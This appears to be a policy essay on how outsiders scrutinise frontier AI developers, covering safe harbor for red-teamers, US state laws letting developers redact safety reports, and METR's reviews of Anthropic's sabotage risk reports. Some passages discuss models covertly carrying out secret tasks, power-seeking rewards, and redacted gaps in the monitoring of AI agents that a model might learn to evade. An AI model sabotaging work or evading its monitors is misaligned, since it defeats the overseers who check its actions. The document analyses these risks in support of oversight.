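In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that METR's six evaluators cannot audit a leading AI developer. Anthropic had compared them to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. Krell replies that bank inspectors have teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, while METR's six evaluators will struggle just to keep up with the documents.

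A simple calculation partly supports him. Suppose a company has 10,000 records of its models' behaviour, ten of which show a serious fault, and a team has time to read 500. If the team picks records at random, it has about a 40 per cent chance of finding any of the ten. Now suppose an employee mentions that something odd happened in one batch of 1,000 records, and all ten are in that batch. The team is almost certain to find at least one if it reads 500 records from that batch. Six people can therefore achieve a lot if staff tell them where to look, so restrictions on conversations and internal messages may matter more than the size of the team.

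AI tools can also read more than people can, and the August investigators could not have covered their material in six days without them. But the investigators reported that a careful human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes their AI agents made, so the tools have not yet made up for the shortage of people.

### Researchers without an invitation

Many more people could look for faults from outside if the developer let them. Anthropic says that its public bug bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtler problems that take deep technical knowledge. But uninvited researchers, unlike government testers, risk being banned. OpenAI switched off its system for banning accounts while AISI tested its safeguards. It says that anyone else who tried to develop such attacks would probably trigger its monitoring and eventually lose their account.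 Monitoring meant to stop criminals would therefore also stop an honest academic running the same tests.

Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who test a model in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing flaws. Developers would also protect these researchers' accounts, for example by letting a university vouch for them or by offering a fair way to appeal a ban. A criminal could pretend to be a researcher, so the protection has to depend on conduct, such as reporting a flaw privately, not selling it, and harming nobody. The developer can keep blocking dangerous answers during the tests, because the commitments only limit how it punishes researchers.

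Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues call for a standard form for reporting AI flaws, for developers to accept reports about a wide range of problems, and for a shared centre that passes each report to everyone it may concern. Software has had similar arrangements for years, but AI particularly needs them because an attack that works on one company's model often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one developer may leave the rest exposed.

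Such a centre would hold a valuable collection of unfixed flaws, so it would need strong security and an embargo on the details. It would also have to decide how to handle reports about open-weight models, since developers can't repair the copies people already have, even under a publication deadline.

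## Laws that let AI developers redact safety reports

METR and the other testers work inside OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies invited them, but laws in California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish documents about the dangers of their models. All three laws also let developers decide which parts of those documents to black out.

### What California requires

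California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The law (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires these developers to publish two main documents. The first is a framework that explains how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks and protects unreleased weights from theft. The second is a transparency report for each new model, which summarizes the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

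A developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The description can be vaguer if a precise one would reveal what the redaction is meant to protect. If a company removed a passage about a gap in its monitoring, for instance, it would not have to say where the gap was.

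Trade secrets are a commercial reason for redaction, while the other permitted reasons mostly concern security. A developer has to state its justification, so readers should at least learn which kind of reason it claims, something Cal.com's customers and NHS England's patients could not demand.

SB 53's redaction rule applies only to text that a developer has put in the document. A developer that blacks out a paragraph about a weakness must mark the gap and give a reason. But the law requires summaries of risk assessments, which always omit some details, so a developer can leave the paragraph out without explanation, provided that the result is not materially false or misleading.

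Some documents go only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and all frontier developers must report serious incidents within 15 days. The public cannot obtain the summaries or the incident reports through a records request. The legislature exempted them because releasing them might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, with the details combined and the names removed. Very few companies train frontier models, so a report on one or two incidents will either be vague or make the company easy to guess.

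### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The redaction clause in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is almost identical to California's, including the five-year period. But New York requires the framework to be "in detail", and it lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make further rules, which could require developers to send the office their frameworks. The act does not specify whether those copies would be unredacted.

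An earlier New York draft would have let officials see much more. The public would have received a redacted safety plan, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could have requested a version with only the redactions required by federal law. An outside auditor would have seen the unredacted material each year. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final act has no audit requirement or whistleblower protections.

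In May 2026, New York state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill to bring back a form of audit. An outside verifier would judge each year whether a developer's redactions complied with the act, and officials could inspect the verifier's full report (New York State Senate, 2026). None of the three state laws requires a review of redactions so explicitly.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first US law to make large AI developers hire an outside auditor. The yearly audits begin in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must receive the unredacted version of everything the developer publishes to comply with the law. The developer can require the auditor to read it on site without taking notes. Neither may have a financial interest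 in the other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that contains the redaction rule, so the audit report ought to mention any unnecessary redaction. But the developer publishes that report "with appropriate redactions" and sends the attorney general the same redacted copy. Even on request, the attorney general is entitled only to a version with the permitted redactions. A developer could not lawfully remove a criticism just because it was embarrassing, but officials reading the redacted copy might not realise if one had been removed for that reason. The act would work better if the auditor sent the full report directly to the attorney general.

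### The EU's arrangement

The EU AI Act relies more on the regulator than on the public for scrutiny. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, but they prepare most of the technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and for companies that build on their models. Article 78 bars officials from disclosing trade secrets, source code and other confidential information.

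A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds detail for the most capable models. Developers that sign it give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, in full unless national security law prevents it. They publish summaries of these documents if needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

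| Rules | Who outside the company is entitled to the full text? | Who can act on an improper redaction? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | The attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody, unless the new office makes a rule | The attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An auditor hired by the developer, from 2028 | The auditor can report it, and the attorney general can sue |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The AI Office | The European Commission, through the AI Office |

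In California and New York, the regulator normally reads the same redacted documents as everyone else. An attorney general could presumably obtain the full text during an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect an improper redaction. In California, an employee might provide that reason. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious risks from retaliation for reporting a violation to the attorney general, and some of those staff will have read the full text.

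Members of the public cannot sue over a redaction under New York's act, and only the attorney general can bring a case under California's. Carahsoft, a technology supplier that has summarised the Illinois act, reports the same arrangement there. An academic in these states who thinks a redaction is hiding a fault can complain but cannot sue. In Europe, the AI Office receives the full text and has the power to act on it, though the public may see less of it and has to trust the office to read it carefully.

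### Five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6

Outsiders have checked the redactions in a few safety reports. In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6, meaning the risk that the model, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR says in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that it read the full text, including five passages missing from the public version, where a footnote marked each gap.

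For each of Anthropic's five redactions, METR asked what had been removed, whether the stated reason was right, whether the redaction fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether it affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic gave protecting intellectual property as its reason for four of the redactions. METR accepted this label, although it found that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic removed the fifth passage for "public safety reasons", and METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security.

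METR concluded that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to what the public knew about the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible.

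Most of these redactions therefore protected the company's business, and Anthropic said so. SB 53 might not have allowed a developer to redact the passage that was only commercially sensitive, because the law permits redactions for trade secrets but does not mention commercial sensitivity in general. Many kinds of business information can count as trade secrets, so the passage might still have qualified, but a developer would have to argue that it did.

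METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) similarly found redactions justified on balance, in a report where they mattered more. That report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed the company's models as of summer 2025. Anthropic removed details of how it filtered training data, how it trained its models, how the models differed from one generation to the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. It cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity.

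Some of the removed details supported the report's conclusion that its findings about Claude Opus 4 also applied to the newer Opus 4.1. METR agreed with that conclusion partly because of information the public could not see. It asked Anthropic to summarise the missing evidence, and the final version describes the kind of evidence Anthropic had shared. Readers still have to trust METR about what that evidence showed, but they know which conclusion depends on it.

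### What the report left out

METR also sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report, and the private answers changed several of METR's judgements. METR downgraded one problem, a lack of information about whether training rewarded the model for seeking power, from significant to minor after Anthropic supplied more results. Among other things, METR learned that an automated scan of the training tasks had failed to run on 4 per cent of them.

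Another answer concerned a test of how well the model could carry out a secret task unnoticed. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had flaws and that the model had probably done worse than reported. METR was slightly reassured about the model but became slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. The public report had also argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was so similar to the previous model. After learning privately how the training had changed, METR doubted that the older model's behaviour offered much assurance about Opus 4.6.

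Anthropic had left all of this out of the report rather than redacting it, and METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included it. In this case, the omitted information changed METR's ratings more than the redacted information did. The state laws don't require developers to mark or explain omissions. The public learned about the failed scan and the flawed experiments because METR could publish them.

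METR's reports can contain redactions too. Lucas Sato, who works there, has listed what METR removed from an evaluation of an OpenAI model, including some long extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato wrote that the removals did not affect the conclusions or the tone.

### Weaknesses in monitoring

The redactions in a later Anthropic report have a stronger security justification. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, notes that the company acknowledged gaps in its monitoring of AI agents but described some specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version. Anthropic did this to keep the details out of search indexes and training data. AI models learn from text on the web, so a published account of how to avoid the monitoring might reach the models being monitored.

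That threat model specifies an attacker and the step that secrecy makes harder, and the break-in at Hugging Face makes it plausible. It also fits Swire's view that secrecy often helps monitoring when it doesn't help other defences. The blog's author called the decision reasonable but "a notable extra gap in transparency".

The justification for redacting should expire when Anthropic fixes the weaknesses. An embargo on a software flaw normally ends with publication, but the redaction clauses in the three state laws do not require a developer to restore a redacted passage once the danger has passed. A developer could set a date for reconsidering each redaction, much as the UK's Government Digital Service asks teams to renew their reasons for keeping code closed.

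The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August document also redacted an incident. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of such reports but had not asked for one. A redacted incident is a good candidate for an audit, because the public can't tell whether the missing details would help an attacker or embarrass the company.

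Anthropic's updated safety policy requires it to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports, according to Webull, and lets it divide the review of the full text among several outsiders. This limits what any one reviewer could leak, but a reviewer might read about a weak monitor without learning that the model is good at evading monitors, because someone else reviewed that part.

### What a transparency score can measure

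The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives AI companies one point for each of 100 items of information they make public. The items include where the training data came from, how much computing power the company used, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

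The researchers changed many of the questions and the set of companies between editions, so the fall does not mean that every company became more secretive. An average of 40 still leaves much undisclosed, and the gap between IBM and the lowest scorers shows that companies have considerable choice about what to publish.

The index can't show why a company withheld something. A developer loses the same point whether it hides how much computing power it used because a competitor could estimate its costs, hides it because the figure would help a hostile state plan a similar model, or never recorded it in a form it could publish.

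Labelled redactions could supply some of the missing information. If every developer had to give a reason for each redaction, researchers could count how many were made for commercial reasons and how many for security. Someone would still need to check the labels, because a company might label a commercial redaction as security to make it look more respectable. Each label would also need to describe what was removed. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't tell what it was about.

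### Would developers write less down?

Developers have reasons to overuse a right to redact. Disclosing a weakness hurts the developer, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The state laws let the developer decide first what to redact, and the officials who could challenge that decision do not normally see what it removed. Under SB 53 the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the companies with the heaviest duties. Bad publicity might cost a developer more, but only if someone discovered that it had redacted too much.

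METR's reviews offer little evidence of excessive redaction, but they cover only one company, which had asked for the review. They suggest that a developer redacts sparingly when it knows a competent outsider will read the full text, though it may behave differently when it expects no such reader.

Supporters of redaction reply that a developer forbidden to black anything out would write vaguer reports. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises checked redactions as a way to report on risks without leaking sensitive information. If SB 53 banned redaction, a developer could summarise a weakness in one bland sentence and put the details in an internal memo. Readers would not see that something had been withheld or why, and the state could not be sure that the full passage would be kept for five years.

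This is a good argument for allowing redactions as long as the law leaves the content of the reports so open. It is weaker if the law also specifies what developers must record. The earlier New York draft would have made them keep enough detail about their tests and results for outsiders to repeat the tests, and a developer could not have avoided that duty by writing a shorter report. But legislators cannot list every danger in advance, and they might not have thought to ask about weaknesses in the monitoring of AI agents. The public depends on developers to volunteer information about such dangers, so it makes sense to let them redact the details that would help attackers.

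A state could reduce the overuse of redactions without receiving every secret by requiring developers to publish a cryptographic commitment to the full report, like those in Anthropic's ledger of software flaws. A company then could not secretly change the unredacted text it had kept. The developer would have to add a long random number to the file before creating the commitment, so that nobody could recover a short redaction, such as a single figure, by guessing.

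Officials could inspect a random sample of redactions. Suppose a developer makes 20 redactions a year, five of them unjustified, and each of the 20 has a 10 per cent chance of inspection. Officials would read about two redacted passages a year and have a 41 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the unjustified ones. To deter unjustified redactions, inspectors would need enough expertise to recognise them, and penalties would have to be large enough for the risk to matter to developers.
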